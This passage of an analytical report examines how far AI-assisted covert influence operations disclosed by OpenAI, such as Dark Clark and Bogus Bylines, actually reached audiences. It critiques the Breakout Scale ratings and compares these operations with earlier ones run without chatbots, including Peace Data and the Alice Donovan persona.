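This check works well when operators invent a success, but less well when they falsely claim credit for a real event, because the news story exists either way. To show that the operators were involved, investigators need a detail that an outsider could not have known at the time. In the Peruvian case, the authorities announced the forgery on 17 July, so an internal report from before that date describing a fake education email would be strong evidence of inside knowledge. Photographs that schools had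 sent only to the Gmail address would be even stronger evidence.

If the operators had merely read about the school in the newspaper and claimed it as their own work, the letter, the events and the Polish politician's reaction would still be real, but they would belong to somebody else's operation. Dark Clark would then lose the main reason for its rating. OpenAI's attribution is probably right, because the hoax closely fits the operators' other work in its target and its use of a false identity, and OpenAI has seen their accounts, but outsiders can check this step less than any other in the argument.

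### The Iranian articles

Outsiders can check the reach of Bogus Bylines more directly, because the articles appeared in public under known names. OpenAI did not name the outlets that published the almost 100 articles it counted, but journalists found some of them. NPR reported that NBC News had counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in Middle East Monitor, a website based in Britain.

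A single outlet published 21 articles, about a fifth of OpenAI's total, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. An editor who has published a writer once is more likely to accept the next pitch, so these articles are not 21 independent successes. A few receptive editors could account for a large part of the campaign. ChatGPT's help may have mattered most for the first pitch to each of them, when the editor had nothing else by which to judge the writer.

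Middle East Monitor did not answer NPR's questions but has taken down the authors' pages. Daily Kos replied that its community section, where Ervin B. Hoskins posted, is separate from its staff reports. This is a fair defence. No editor there had to accept the Hoskins posts, so they should not count as successful pitches either.

OpenAI's most impressive figure for the Iranian articles is that one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. That figure doesn't measure how many people read the article. Followers build up over years, and some have stopped using Facebook or follow hundreds of other pages. The outlet may not have shared the article on Facebook at all. If it did, Facebook would have shown the post to some of the followers, and fewer would have opened it.

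Far fewer people may read an article than follow the page that posts it. To use invented percentages, if Facebook showed the post to 2 per cent of 2 million followers, 40,000 people would see the headline. If 1 per cent of them clicked on it, 400 would open the article, and not all of them would finish it. The true figures could be several times higher or lower. OpenAI could not look them up, though the outlet could do so in its own web statistics.

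In an earlier case, which it called Vague Focus, OpenAI warned against relying on the follower count of Focus Lens News, an X account with 17,000 followers. The account had posted for three days in 2014 under another name and then stayed silent until 2024, a pattern typical of hijacked accounts. A real publication's followers are presumably more genuine, but treating them all as readers would be just as wrong.

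The placements could still be useful to whoever paid for them even if few people read them. Middle East Monitor's readers probably include people with a professional interest in the region, and an article there can turn up in a search or in someone's footnotes long after publication. A client who wanted to reach a few hundred such people might be very satisfied, though that would be a different kind of success from reaching the mass audience that 2 million followers suggests.

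### One team, one chatbot and two results

Established outlets published the Iranian articles, which OpenAI rated a 4 on the Breakout Scale. The same team's social media comments drew little response, and OpenAI rated them a 2.

This contrast is the closest either operation comes to an experiment. The same operators used the same chatbot and wrote about many of the same subjects during the same war. If access to ChatGPT were enough to give propaganda an audience, the comments should have had one too.

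The most obvious difference is where the content appeared. An article in an established outlet comes with the outlet's regular readers and some of its credibility, while a comment from an unknown account has neither. The comments had the distribution problem that Nimmo described in 2024, which the articles avoided.

But the articles and comments differed in more than their channel. The articles were long and in English, while the comments were short and sometimes in Persian. ChatGPT generated the comments in batches but refined drafts for the articles, which implies that somebody had already worked on them. A carefully argued essay might have done better than a batch of comments even if the operators had posted both on X. The Daily Kos posts could help show whether the channel mattered, because they put a persona's writing on an open platform with no editor. If those posts drew as little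 response as the comments, while articles under the same byline got a better response in edited outlets, the channel would be the most likely explanation.

Another problem is that OpenAI measured the comments and the articles differently. It judged the comments by the response they got, which was visibly poor, and the articles mainly by where they appeared. Nobody outside the outlets knows how many people read the articles. An article on a minor foreign affairs site may have had a few dozen readers, and more people than that may have seen a batch of ignored comments. The gap between a 4 and a 2 reflects a real difference in who accepted the content, but not a measured difference in audience. I would still be surprised if the comments had reached more people.

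### How much a 5 can tell us

Dark Clark received a 5 because a politician reacted. Without that reaction, the same letter, school events and press stories would have earned a 4 at most, though their audience in Peru and Poland would have been almost the same size. Because one person's decision to comment can change a rating by a whole category, the ratings are bound to be somewhat erratic, and a difference of one category between two operations may be due to luck.

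Analysts could also disagree about the number. A strict analyst might doubt that a nationalist magazine counts as mainstream media, or that a politician amplifies a story by answering a journalist's question about it. A more generous one could argue for a 6 because the hoax led to concrete action. At least one school apparently held the event, and Peru's education authority then sent orders to all seven of Lima's local offices. OpenAI presumably stopped at 5 because the authority was correcting the forgery, although the teachers who put up the portraits had believed it.

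The difficulty arises partly because Nimmo designed the scale for content that spreads in public, and the forged letter went to schools by email. In the Vague Focus case, OpenAI rated only the public-facing part of the operation and said it had too little evidence to assess the impact of the "social engineering", meaning attempts to trick particular people into doing something. The Peruvian letter was also social engineering. Getting teachers to stage an event for a foreign power was arguably the operators' most remarkable achievement, but the scale has no obvious place for it unless the press covers the event.

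A large audience does not necessarily raise an operation's rating. In an operation called Stop News, OpenAI found a YouTube channel with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or cited them in the media, so the views did not raise the rating. A Polish article with far fewer readers could still raise Dark Clark's rating to 5 if the right person read it.

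A 5 also does not mean that anybody changed their mind. A far-right Polish politician probably had an opinion of Bandera before the fake about a school in Lima. OpenAI similarly wrote that the fake "both fed on, and fed into" existing tensions between Ukrainians and Poles. The operators gave the politician a new occasion to express a view, which may be all they wanted, but that is a smaller effect than persuasion.

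Despite all this, there is a good case for using the scale, because most of the alternatives are worse. The operators' own figures are unreliable, and outlets rarely publish how many people read an article. Measuring belief would require surveys before and after people saw the material, which nobody conducts while an operation is still secret. By contrast, investigators can look up a politician's public reaction for themselves, even if they distrust each other.

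The scale doesn't depend on raw numbers, which is also partly a strength. Operators can buy views and followers, and the Stop News case shows that even a respectable view count may have no further effect. A politician or an established outlet can carry a claim to people who would never have come across the operators' accounts, and make it harder to dismiss. A 5 is therefore a reasonable warning that an operation has become more dangerous, even if its audience is still small.

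OpenAI put Stop News in Category 3 in October 2024, largely because of apparent "information partnerships", but revisited that rating in its report a year later. The ratings are most useful when read as provisional summaries of particular events, which can turn out to matter more or less than they first seemed to.

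## How the result compares with OpenAI's earlier reports

In its first report on covert influence operations, published in May 2024, OpenAI covered five operations and found no sign that ChatGPT had brought any of them a larger audience. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. In October 2026, Dark Clark scored 5 and the Bogus Bylines articles scored 4. The cases in between suggest that the effectiveness of AI propaganda changed less than those ratings alone might imply. Operators who posted on their own accounts and websites did about as badly in 2026 as in 2024, and the high ratings went to operators who got somebody else to publish their material.

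### The record from May 2024 to August 2026

The five operations of May 2024 came from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI found that all five used its models to produce more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. So these operations already had two of the benefits that OpenAI listed in October 2026, scale and fluency, but those benefits did not bring in readers. Some operators had the models write replies to their own posts, which made their accounts look more popular than they were. Some carelessly published the models' refusal messages on social media and their websites.

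The table lists 14 of the operations that OpenAI reported before October 2026. OpenAI's total had reached 30 by that month, and the table leaves out Fish Food and No Bell, both from February 2026. A dash marks missing information, not a zero.

| Reported | Operation and origin | What ChatGPT did | Main channel | Engagement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar, Russia | Debugged a Telegram bot; wrote short comments | Telegram | No substantial audience | 2 at most |
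| May 2024 | Doppelganger, Russia | Wrote comments in five languages; translated and edited articles | X, 9GAG, its own websites | No substantial audience | 2 at most |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage, China | Wrote posts in several languages; debugged code | X, Medium, Blogspot | No substantial audience | 2 at most |
| May 2024 | International Union of Virtual Media, Iran | Wrote and translated long articles | Its own website | No substantial audience | 2 at most |
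| May 2024 | Zero Zeno, Israel | Wrote articles and comments | Instagram, Facebook, X, its own websites | No substantial audience | 2 at most |
| August 2024 | Storm-2035, Iran | Wrote long articles and short comments | Its own websites, X, Instagram | Few or no likes and shares on most posts | Low end of 2 |
| October 2024 | Stop News, Russia | Wrote text and made images | Its own websites, social media | — | 3, later cut to 2 |
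| February 2025 | Sponsored Discontent, China | Translated and expanded articles; wrote comments | Latin American news sites; X | Minimal for comments, unknown for articles | 4 |
| February 2025 | Empowering Ghana, origin — | Wrote comments on the operation's own posts | A website and five social media platforms | 1,535 followers on X, about 1,500 on YouTube | 2 |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review, China | Wrote posts and internal performance reviews | Facebook, Reddit, web forums | No followers or likes on two Facebook pages | — |
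| October 2025 | Stop News again | Wrote articles, video scripts and prompts for video models | YouTube, TikTok, X, its own websites | 172 followers on X; 255,000 views on YouTube | 2 |
| October 2025 | Nine-emdash Line, China | Wrote social media posts, mostly in English | Several platforms | — | — |
| June 2026 | Data Center Bandwagon, China | Wrote comments, code and work reports; made images | X and other platforms | Little authentic engagement | 2 |
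| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs, China | Wrote comments; drew cartoons; edited work reports | X | Little or none on most posts | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute, Russia | Wrote promotional posts and replies; made logos | Telegram, Substack, X, Facebook, LinkedIn | Few views on typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most Telegram channels | Low end of 3 |

OpenAI assigned the ratings itself. The source for Data Center Bandwagon's 2 is CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, which reported that OpenAI had rated the two June 2026 campaigns a 1 and a 2. The 1 was for Tech and Tariffs, which OpenAI found on a single platform.

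Most of these operations failed in much the same way. Empowering Ghana posed as a youth organisation before Ghana's 2024 presidential election. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that its operators used ChatGPT largely to simulate an audience by commenting on their own posts. Few real people joined in. OpenAI found that a typical post on its X account got a single-digit or low double-digit number of engagements, and found no case of mainstream media picking up its content. The operations' subjects varied much more than their results. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) describes a Chinese network whose English posts accused Vietnam of damaging the environment in the South China Sea.

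Sneer Review's operators used ChatGPT for office paperwork before Dark Clark's did, having it write what OpenAI took to be internal policy documents and performance reviews. One of the Data Center Bandwagon team's work reports analysed Facebook's groups, advertising tools and recommendation system for ways to increase the team's reach. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) says the accounts also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms. The team used AI to plan, write, illustrate and automate its work on a subject that already angered many Americans, but Nimmo told CyberScoop that OpenAI saw no sign of success. Operations at the bottom and the top of the scale have both used ChatGPT to write reports, which is another reason to doubt that the reports contributed much to Dark Clark's score of 5.

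Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain, comes closest to a test of whether more AI brings more readers, because OpenAI examined it twice, a year apart. By 2025 its operators had turned to short videos. For the most elaborate ones, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), they had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, and asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video model. Other videos had an AI-generated newsreader. The audience stayed small. No post on the main X account got more than four retweets, and the TikTok channel averaged 105 likes a video.

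OpenAI also lowered the operation's rating that year, from 3 to 2. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers had found that the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional, and that its operators had used technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators knowing.

This correction matters for Bogus Bylines because an article can appear on a real outlet's website without an editor having wanted it there. In the Iranian case, the account records contain pitches to editors, and Middle East Monitor had set up author pages, so it is much more likely that editors accepted the articles. But OpenAI took a year to correct the Stop News rating, and the October 2026 ratings are still new and could also change.

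### An earlier rating of 4

OpenAI had already rated one operation a 4 in February 2025. Its operators, who were probably in China, asked ChatGPT to translate publicly available Chinese-language articles into Spanish and expand them. The resulting articles attacked the United States over homelessness, drugs, political violence and foreign policy. Latin American news sites published them, often on the day ChatGPT produced them, and nearly always under the same man's name. OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) lists 19 of these articles. In *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025), Nimmo told Axios that, as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had caught a Chinese operation doing this in Latin America before.

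The operation got its name because the operators seem to have paid for at least some of the space. The Peruvian site Wapa labelled one article as sponsored, and the operators had ChatGPT translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. The speed of publication is also consistent with payment, since editors seldom print an unsolicited essay on the day it arrives.

The choice of outlets also suggests a commercial arrangement. Fourteen of the 19 articles appeared in Peru, in La República, El Popular, Líbero and Wapa. All four belong to the same publishing group, so a single deal could account for most of the list. Líbero, a sports daily, ran an essay on opaque election speeches and the manipulation of public opinion, which a football editor seems unlikely to have chosen on its merits.

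OpenAI gave the operation a 4 because the news sites were widely read, but acknowledged it could not measure how many people engaged with the articles. The same caution applies to the Iranian placements, because the best available figure for them is also the size of the outlet.

This earlier rating of 4 weakens the claim that the October operations penetrated further than anything before them. The claim holds for Dark Clark, the only operation rated 5, but not for Bogus Bylines, whose articles got the same rating on OpenAI's scale as a Chinese team's had 20 months earlier. The Iranians did place about five times as many articles as OpenAI listed for the Chinese, and there is no evidence that they paid for them. But most of theirs appeared in small and midsize publications on international affairs, whereas the Chinese team got into national newspapers in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador. Nobody has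 the figures to say which campaign had more readers, though the Chinese one would be a reasonable guess.

The Chinese team also wrote short comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident who had taught at the Communist Party's Central Party School, and posted them on X while posing as Americans and Indians. The accounts had few followers and the comments got almost no response. OpenAI later found the same contrast between articles and comments in Bogus Bylines. The contrast is less likely to be a quirk of the Iranian team now that two teams have produced it, in different countries and mostly in different languages.

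### The International Burke Institute

The closest precedent for Dark Clark is the International Burke Institute, the Russian-run "expert community" that OpenAI exposed on 25 August 2026. Each operation centred on a sham research organisation and used ChatGPT for peripheral tasks.

The operators registered the institute's website in February 2025 and listed famous experts on it, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Fortune (2026) contacted one author who had not known the site was using her name. At least two of the listed experts, the Israeli scholar Shlomo Avineri and the Chinese jurist Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed.

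The operators copied almost all of the research and got some of the attributions badly wrong. Three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, including Kate Hooper, wrote one of the articles, on migration. The Burke Institute credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used her real photograph. A person or a program had apparently confused the two names.

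The operators were bad at producing articles that looked original, and ChatGPT would have been rather good at it. Anyone who suspects that an article was copied can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the source, but an essay newly written by a chatbot has no source to find. The operators had access to ChatGPT and still copied. They may have preferred real scholarship because experts would recognise it as competent, or copying may simply have been quicker. Either way, their choice is evidence that people with access to a chatbot don't necessarily use it where it would help most.

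One of the operators used ChatGPT to make a profile picture for "American Observer", a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet. The channel's description promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". This was among the first things a visitor would see, and ChatGPT could have corrected it in a few seconds.

The institute's own work was a "sovereignty index" that scored countries in a way that flattered Russia, and long reports on France, Germany and the United States that accompanied it. OpenAI found that its models had not written these reports either. ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts and also replies to real Substack users, which typically ended by asking the reader to follow the institute.

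Real people in Israel may also have helped. OpenAI found traces of a handful who seemed to have represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles, but it could not determine whether they knew the operators in Russia. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, nobody signed its statement, and it names no founder or leader.

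The Social Research Center looks more convincing than the Burke Institute. Its articles were original, its staff were real, and it does not seem to have used anyone else's name. Those differences don't explain why Dark Clark was rated 5 and the Burke Institute a low 3, because the 5 came from the Peruvian hoax. OpenAI has not published a separate rating for the centre, so there is no evidence that it had a larger audience than the Burke Institute.

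In August OpenAI described one operation as the most elaborate Russia-linked operation it had disrupted. Six weeks later it called the Social Research Center the most complex front it had seen. This could mean that Russian operators had begun to build better fronts, or that OpenAI had become better at finding them.

### Whether real outlets reach further than fake accounts

OpenAI attributes the range of results across the 30 operations to the channels they used, with real media outlets reaching further than fake accounts. The cases in the table are consistent with that explanation. Every operation there that relied on its own accounts and websites was rated 3 or below, and the only one that got into established newspapers was rated 4.

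But part of this result is built into the scale, because an operation meets the criterion for a 4 as soon as an established newspaper publishes its article. If two operations each reached 500 people, one through an essay in a national newspaper and the other through fake accounts on X and Facebook, the first would get a 4 and the second probably a 2. Comparing channels by rating would therefore suggest that newspapers reach more people even if they didn't.

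The comparison also leaves out failed attempts at placement. Suppose ten teams pitch articles to editors and two succeed. Those two count as operations that landed content in real outlets. OpenAI would probably classify the other eight by whatever they posted on their own websites and accounts. Fake accounts get counted even if nobody reads them, because anyone can post. To learn which method works better, OpenAI would have to compare everyone who tried to place articles with everyone who tried to use fake accounts, and it can identify the first group only when the pitches appear in its records.

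A better test is to compare operations with similar people and similar material. The best evidence of this kind comes from the two teams that wrote both articles and comments, and the Iranian cases provide more. The International Union of Virtual Media was already using ChatGPT to write long articles in early 2024, and so was Storm-2035 that summer. Both published them on their own websites, and neither was rated above 2. Two years later, the Bogus Bylines team offered long articles to other people's outlets and was rated 4. The three teams differed in other ways, and the last had better models, so this is not a controlled comparison. But it does show that Iranian operators could produce long articles with ChatGPT well before they received a higher rating.

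OpenAI's conclusion is probably right, though its 30 cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests. An established outlet already has readers, which a new fake account has to find. How much difference this makes is still unknown.

### Distribution that a chatbot can and cannot supply

Nimmo's remark in 2024 that AI does not solve the problem of distribution has held up well. OpenAI had made the same point in its first report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), under the heading "Distribution matters". Nearly all the operators who later achieved some distribution did so by means other than a chatbot. The Chinese team apparently paid newspapers. Stop News placed its material on other people's websites. The Burke Institute's operators ran Telegram channels with thousands of followers, and the Dark Clark team impersonated education officials.

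Bogus Bylines is the exception, because ChatGPT's English may have helped persuade the editors who controlled distribution. Better English can help in this way only when editors base their decisions on the writing. It would not have helped the Burke Institute's posts on X, which needed no editor's approval but which few people saw.

The Chinese case suggests a way to estimate the value of ChatGPT's help. If newspapers sell space, a team with poor English and some money can buy the space that the Iranians got with polished writing. The price of about 100 sponsored articles in small foreign affairs publications would then be a rough upper limit on that value, at least for a client who had the money.

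The real value might be higher than that for two reasons. A "sponsored" label tells readers that somebody paid, which defeats much of the purpose of a false front. An Iranian buyer, unlike a Chinese company, would also run into sanctions when trying to pay a Western publisher. So free acceptance under an American-sounding name was worth more to the Iranians than it would have been to most of the other operators on OpenAI's list.

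### Whether October 2026 overturns the earlier finding

In May 2024, OpenAI said that the operations had not gained meaningful reach "as a result of our services", a finding about AI's contribution. Its Breakout Scale ratings of October 2026 cover reach from any cause, so the 2024 finding could still be true of Dark Clark even if OpenAI rated that operation accurately.

The October report mostly fits the earlier ones. OpenAI rated batches of AI-written comments from unknown accounts a 2, as it might have in any year since 2024. It rated articles in real outlets a 4, as it had in February 2025. Only a politician's public reaction, which raised Dark Clark to a 5, had no precedent, and it resulted from a hoax in which ChatGPT has no known part.

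The Iranian articles are harder to reconcile with the 2024 finding, because ChatGPT worked on the text that editors accepted. If that counts as reach gained through OpenAI's services, the finding no longer holds for every operation. By that standard, it had already stopped holding in February 2025, when Peruvian newspapers printed essays that ChatGPT had translated and expanded. OpenAI's reports show exceptions gradually accumulating among operations that placed articles, with the largest so far added in October 2026, but they show no general improvement in what AI-written propaganda achieves.

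### Why the ratings rose

Better models are a poor general explanation for why some operations did better than others. Models improved enormously between May 2024 and October 2026, so if better text brought in more readers, operations of every kind should have done better over the period. Yet the two Chinese campaigns of June 2026, which had access to far stronger models than anyone had in 2024, got a 1 and a 2. The Chinese articles of February 2025 had already got a 4 with much weaker models. Model quality may still have mattered to Bogus Bylines, because writing a long essay that will satisfy an English-speaking editor is harder than writing a comment.

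More capable operators explain Dark Clark better. Its team could hire researchers, pay wages and fabricate a letter that officials in Lima had to disown. If it belonged to Politology, it also inherited years of experience. But resources alone are not enough, since Doppelganger and Spamouflage were persistent operations that worked in many languages, and OpenAI rated neither above 2 in 2024. The Dark Clark team seems to have either chosen its provocation better or been lucky with it, and a single hoax is too little evidence to tell which.

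The war between the United States and Iran must have helped the Iranian writers, but they were getting articles into print before it began. The first appeared in July 2025, a month after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites, when interest in the subject was already high but full-scale war had not started. Although the war is a good explanation for the number of articles, it doesn't explain the rating well, because a few placements would also have earned a 4. The team's comments were unsuccessful even though many dealt with the same events. The war is also unrelated to the hoax about Ukraine in Peruvian schools.

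The remaining possibility is that OpenAI's sample changed while the operations themselves stayed much the same. OpenAI sees only operators who use its models, misses some of those, and chooses which cases to publish. An operation that posts thousands of comments written by ChatGPT gives investigators a lot of text to match with the accounts, but one that mainly asks for memos leaves almost nothing in public. An operation like Dark Clark could easily have gone unnoticed in 2024. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it had greatly expanded its investigative capabilities over the previous year. If it kept improving, it would have begun to catch quieter and more sophisticated operations even if their number had not grown.

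The sample may also be losing the more careful operators. OpenAI's June 2026 report noted that China's strategy for what its operators call "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models run on local machines, where OpenAI cannot see them. If the Chinese teams still in OpenAI's records are the less careful ones, their low ratings would understate what Chinese operators achieve with AI.

The single highest rating could also have fallen among the latest two cases by chance. If the 30 operations include the October pair and ratings followed no trend, the probability of that was 2 in 30, or about 7 per cent, which is unlikely but not remarkable. This calculation assumes that OpenAI's cases are a random draw, which they are not.

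These explanations cover different parts of the results. For Bogus Bylines, the choice to approach editors explains the rating of 4, the war explains much of the volume, and ChatGPT explains some of the editors' willingness. For Dark Clark, the operators' skill and a politician's decision to comment explain nearly everything, and OpenAI's improving ability to find such teams may explain why the case appeared in 2026 and not earlier.

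## Similar operations run before generative AI

Every operation in OpenAI's reports used ChatGPT, but older operations show roughly what operators achieve without it. Three closely resemble the October cases: a false news outlet called Peace Data, an invented American journalist called Alice Donovan, and a network of invented Middle East experts. Peace Data and the network used AI-generated faces as profile pictures, but there is no sign that a language model wrote text for any of the three.

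### Peace Data and the Social Research Center

OpenAI compared the Social Research Center to Peace Data, according to NPR. People linked to the Internet Research Agency ran Peace Data until 1 September 2020, when Facebook removed its 13 accounts and two pages. Before the removal, Nimmo, François and colleagues studied the network for Graphika in *IRA Again*. Nimmo, now at OpenAI, knows the older case well, but that may also make him quicker to see a resemblance to it.

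Peace Data claimed to be a global news organisation. Its website carried English articles dating back to December 2019, and between February and August 2020 it published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic. The operators invented at least six staff members, including an editor-in-chief, "Jake Sullivan", supposedly an American living in the Czech Republic. At first they copied articles from left-wing and anti-Western sites. From mid-March they also published original work by freelancers, whom they recruited through Twitter and online job sites. In one advertisement, they offered $75 an article and asked for at least ten writers "with the lowest rates". Some recruits wrote regularly for other outlets, while others had never been paid for an article before. Nimmo and colleagues found no sign that any of them knew who was paying them.

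This looks a lot like how Dark Clark's operators staffed the Social Research Center. In both operations, much of the work had little to do with the operators' apparent aims. Graphika suspected that Peace Data's operators wanted to turn left-wing voters away from Joe Biden, but only about 5 per cent of the site's English articles were mainly about the American election or its candidates.

Peace Data published over ten times as many articles as OpenAI found from the centre, which shows that a Russian front could fill a website quickly without a chatbot. The article counts are a poor measure of effort, though, because copying an article takes minutes and interviewing an expert can take days.

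Few people read what Peace Data published. Its English Facebook page had 198 likes when Graphika checked. The Arabic page had 14,000, but many of them were probably fake. One Arabic post got eight likes on 19 May, and more than 9,600 when the page repeated it almost word for word the next day. Two genuine American sites republished six of the articles between them, and when one of them tweeted its copy, the tweet got two retweets. Graphika thought the operation's greatest success was fooling its own writers. The operation was less than a year old, so nobody knows what it would have achieved with more time.

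OpenAI's parallel therefore covers the centre's staffing, but not the Peruvian hoax that gave Dark Clark its rating. Russian military intelligence, the GRU, is a better precedent for Dark Clark's supposed leaks. Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* summarises a study of GRU activity from 2014 to 2019. In one case, GRU hackers published documents stolen from the World Anti-Doping Agency, some of which the agency said the hackers had altered. The hackers' own Facebook posts got little response, but Wired and The Guardian wrote about the leak. The GRU also ran a sham think tank, the NBene Group, and an article in an American military law journal cited its work on Crimea. The leak is an imperfect match because stolen documents are more newsworthy than a forged memo. Still, Russian operators had got both leaks and a front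 organisation into respected publications before they had chatbots to use.

None of this evidence covers Dark Clark's most frequent use of ChatGPT, which was writing reports for superiors. The Peace Data persona "Alex Lacusta" tweeted only from Monday to Friday, during a roughly eight-hour shift, which suggests that someone ran the account as an office job. That person may well have had to write reports for a superior too, but no outsider has seen any.

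### Alice Donovan and Sophie Mangal

On 26 February 2016 the editors of CounterPunch, a left-leaning American website, received an email from "a beginner freelance journalist" named Alice Donovan. The FBI was tracking her as part of a counterintelligence operation, according to *Kremlin trolls burned across the Internet as Washington debated options* (2017), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer. An encyclopaedia article on iiab.live adds that the bureau suspected the GRU had created her.

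Election Law Blog quotes the Post as counting at least 11 online publications, including CounterPunch, that ran Alice Donovan's work. She was still publishing in October 2017, according to Talking Points Memo's *Kremlin Troll 'Alice Donovan' Reportedly Writing News As Recently As October*. That one persona got into those outlets in about 20 months, while the seven Bogus Bylines journalists got into about a dozen in 16 months with ChatGPT's help. Some of the outlets that ran Donovan's work may have accepted almost anything, as may some that ran the Iranians' work.

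Donovan's operators got good English by copying published articles. CounterPunch ran five of her stories, and its editors wrote in *Go Ask Alice* (2017) that these did not read like awkward machine translations from Russian. They later learned that she had copied many of her articles. In *Ghosts in the Propaganda Machine*, they traced one to Sophie Mangal of the Inside Syria Media Center and emailed her to apologise. Mangal replied, "For sure, it's my article," and asked for credit in future. Stanford Internet Observatory identified Mangal as a persona invented by the GRU and the Syria centre as a GRU front. If the FBI was right about Donovan, she was a GRU persona too.

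CounterPunch had rejected everything Mangal submitted under her own name. She had never offered it the stolen article, so the rejections don't show how much the byline mattered, but they do suggest that editors were judging something besides the prose. Her reply to the editors was also in noticeably worse English than a professional writer would be expected to use. She asked them to credit her instead of "others suspicious" people. An operator can steal an article or have somebody edit it, but has to answer an editor's email within a day or two. ChatGPT's help with correspondence could therefore have mattered to the Iranian team even if the team had another source of good articles.

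The Syria centre also showed the gap that OpenAI found between fake accounts and real outlets, but without using a chatbot. Its Facebook page published 5,367 posts, which received an average of 0.1 likes each, while its six author personas got its articles onto 142 other websites. That number is not comparable to the dozen Bogus Bylines outlets, because Stanford counted every domain where an article reappeared, whether or not an editor had chosen it.

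Stanford Internet Observatory's *Potemkin Pages & Personas* is based on posts that Facebook had attributed to the GRU and given to the Senate Intelligence Committee. It describes 28 folders of this material, each from at least one Facebook page. The researchers concluded that the GRU's social media tactics seldom worked, and that the exceptions typically relied on mainstream media, uncritical alternative sites or fake authors. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion seven years later from 30 operations that used AI. Getting into other people's publications evidently helps an operation with or without a chatbot.

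### The invented experts of 2020

The closest match for Bogus Bylines is a network that praised the United Arab Emirates and attacked Qatar, Turkey and Iran. The Daily Beast's *Right Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* exposed it in July 2020, but nobody has established who ran it. The network had at least 19 personas, mostly supposed consultants and freelance journalists, who over the previous year had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications, including the Washington Examiner, The Jerusalem Post and the South China Morning Post.

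Other reports repeat these totals, but they took them from the same investigation. The Forward's *Conservative outlets duped into publishing fake Middle East ‘hot takes’* adds some confirmation from the victims. The Jewish News Syndicate was looking into six pieces it had run, and The Jerusalem Post had removed one. Twitter suspended 16 accounts. The Daily Beast's article names 11 of the invented contributors and about 20 outside publications, so a reader can check roughly half of each list. The personas also wrote for two websites that appeared to be part of the operation, The Arab Eye and Persia Now. If the Daily Beast counted those two among the 46, the network fooled 44 outlets.

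The table compares the network with Bogus Bylines, using 90 for "more than 90" and 100 for "almost 100", which slightly favours the Iranians. It lists 12 outlets for Bogus Bylines, the figure in Radio Farda's *گزارش اوپن‌ای‌آی از شبکه‌ای با منشأ ایران*, although Mina (2026) writes "more than a dozen" in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*.

| Measure | Invented experts | Bogus Bylines |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2019 to July 2020 | July 2025 to October 2026 |
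| Calendar months | 13 | 16 |
| Personas | 19 | 7 |
| Articles | 90 | 100 |
| Outlets | 46 | 12 |
| Articles per month | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Articles per persona | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Articles per outlet | 2.0 | 8.3 |

The two teams placed articles at almost the same rate, and the one without a language model was published in nearly four times as many outlets. So the number of Bogus Bylines articles is not evidence that AI gave the operation unusual scale. The Iranian team also used fewer than half as many personas as the older team, even though a chatbot should make it easier to run many of them, since it can write a biography in seconds. The Iranians relied on a small group of editors who published their articles repeatedly.

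The Iranian average doesn't reflect the wartime increase, so the team may have been more productive at its busiest than the older network ever was. OpenAI also counted republished copies, and it is unclear whether the Daily Beast did. But correcting for either would be unlikely to make the similar totals very different.

The older network's best publicity compares well with the October cases. Its Twitter accounts never had more than a few dozen followers each, but Ryan Fournier, co-founder of Students for Trump, promoted one article to nearly a million followers, and a French senator, Nathalie Goulet, praised another. Under Nimmo's published criteria, a senator's endorsement could be enough for a 5, the rating OpenAI gave Dark Clark. Goulet also endorsed what the persona had written, whereas the Polish politician was reacting to news of an event the Russians had staged. Nobody has published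 a rating for the 2020 network, and a strict analyst might require a more famous politician for a 5. But Dark Clark's 5 was a record only among operations OpenAI had disrupted, and the 2020 network may have matched it six years earlier without a chatbot.

### What similar totals leave open

Two teams can publish the same number of articles with very different amounts of work. If, hypothetically, 20 people ran the 2020 network and four ran Bogus Bylines, AI could have made each Iranian operator about five times as productive. If four people ran each operation, the article totals would give no reason to think AI had saved any labour. Nobody outside the teams knows how many people worked on either operation, and we can't infer it from the number of personas because one person can write under a dozen names.

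At the $75 per article that Peace Data offered, 100 articles would have cost $7,500. Like the price of sponsored space, this gives a rough estimate of what ChatGPT's work on the Iranian articles was worth. Over 16 months, that sum would matter little to a government, but it might matter to a small firm working for a fixed fee.

The true saving could be several times larger. Peace Data wanted cheap writers for a website it controlled, and an essay good enough for a sceptical editor would cost more. Somebody would also have to brief the freelancers and check their drafts. But it is hard to see these costs adding up to enough to stop a well-funded client.

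The people behind the 2020 network clearly had access to someone who could write publishable English, perhaps a public relations firm or a few native speakers, so a language model would have added little for them. Their network shows that a campaign of this size was possible without AI, but not that a team of Persian speakers could have run one without such a writer.

### How much bad English mattered to exposure

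Most of the older teams were caught for reasons other than their English, which is evidence against the idea that polished English protects an influence operation. The table shows how each team got its English, which faults outsiders noticed, and what exposed it.

| Operation | Source of its English | Faults in the text | What led to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
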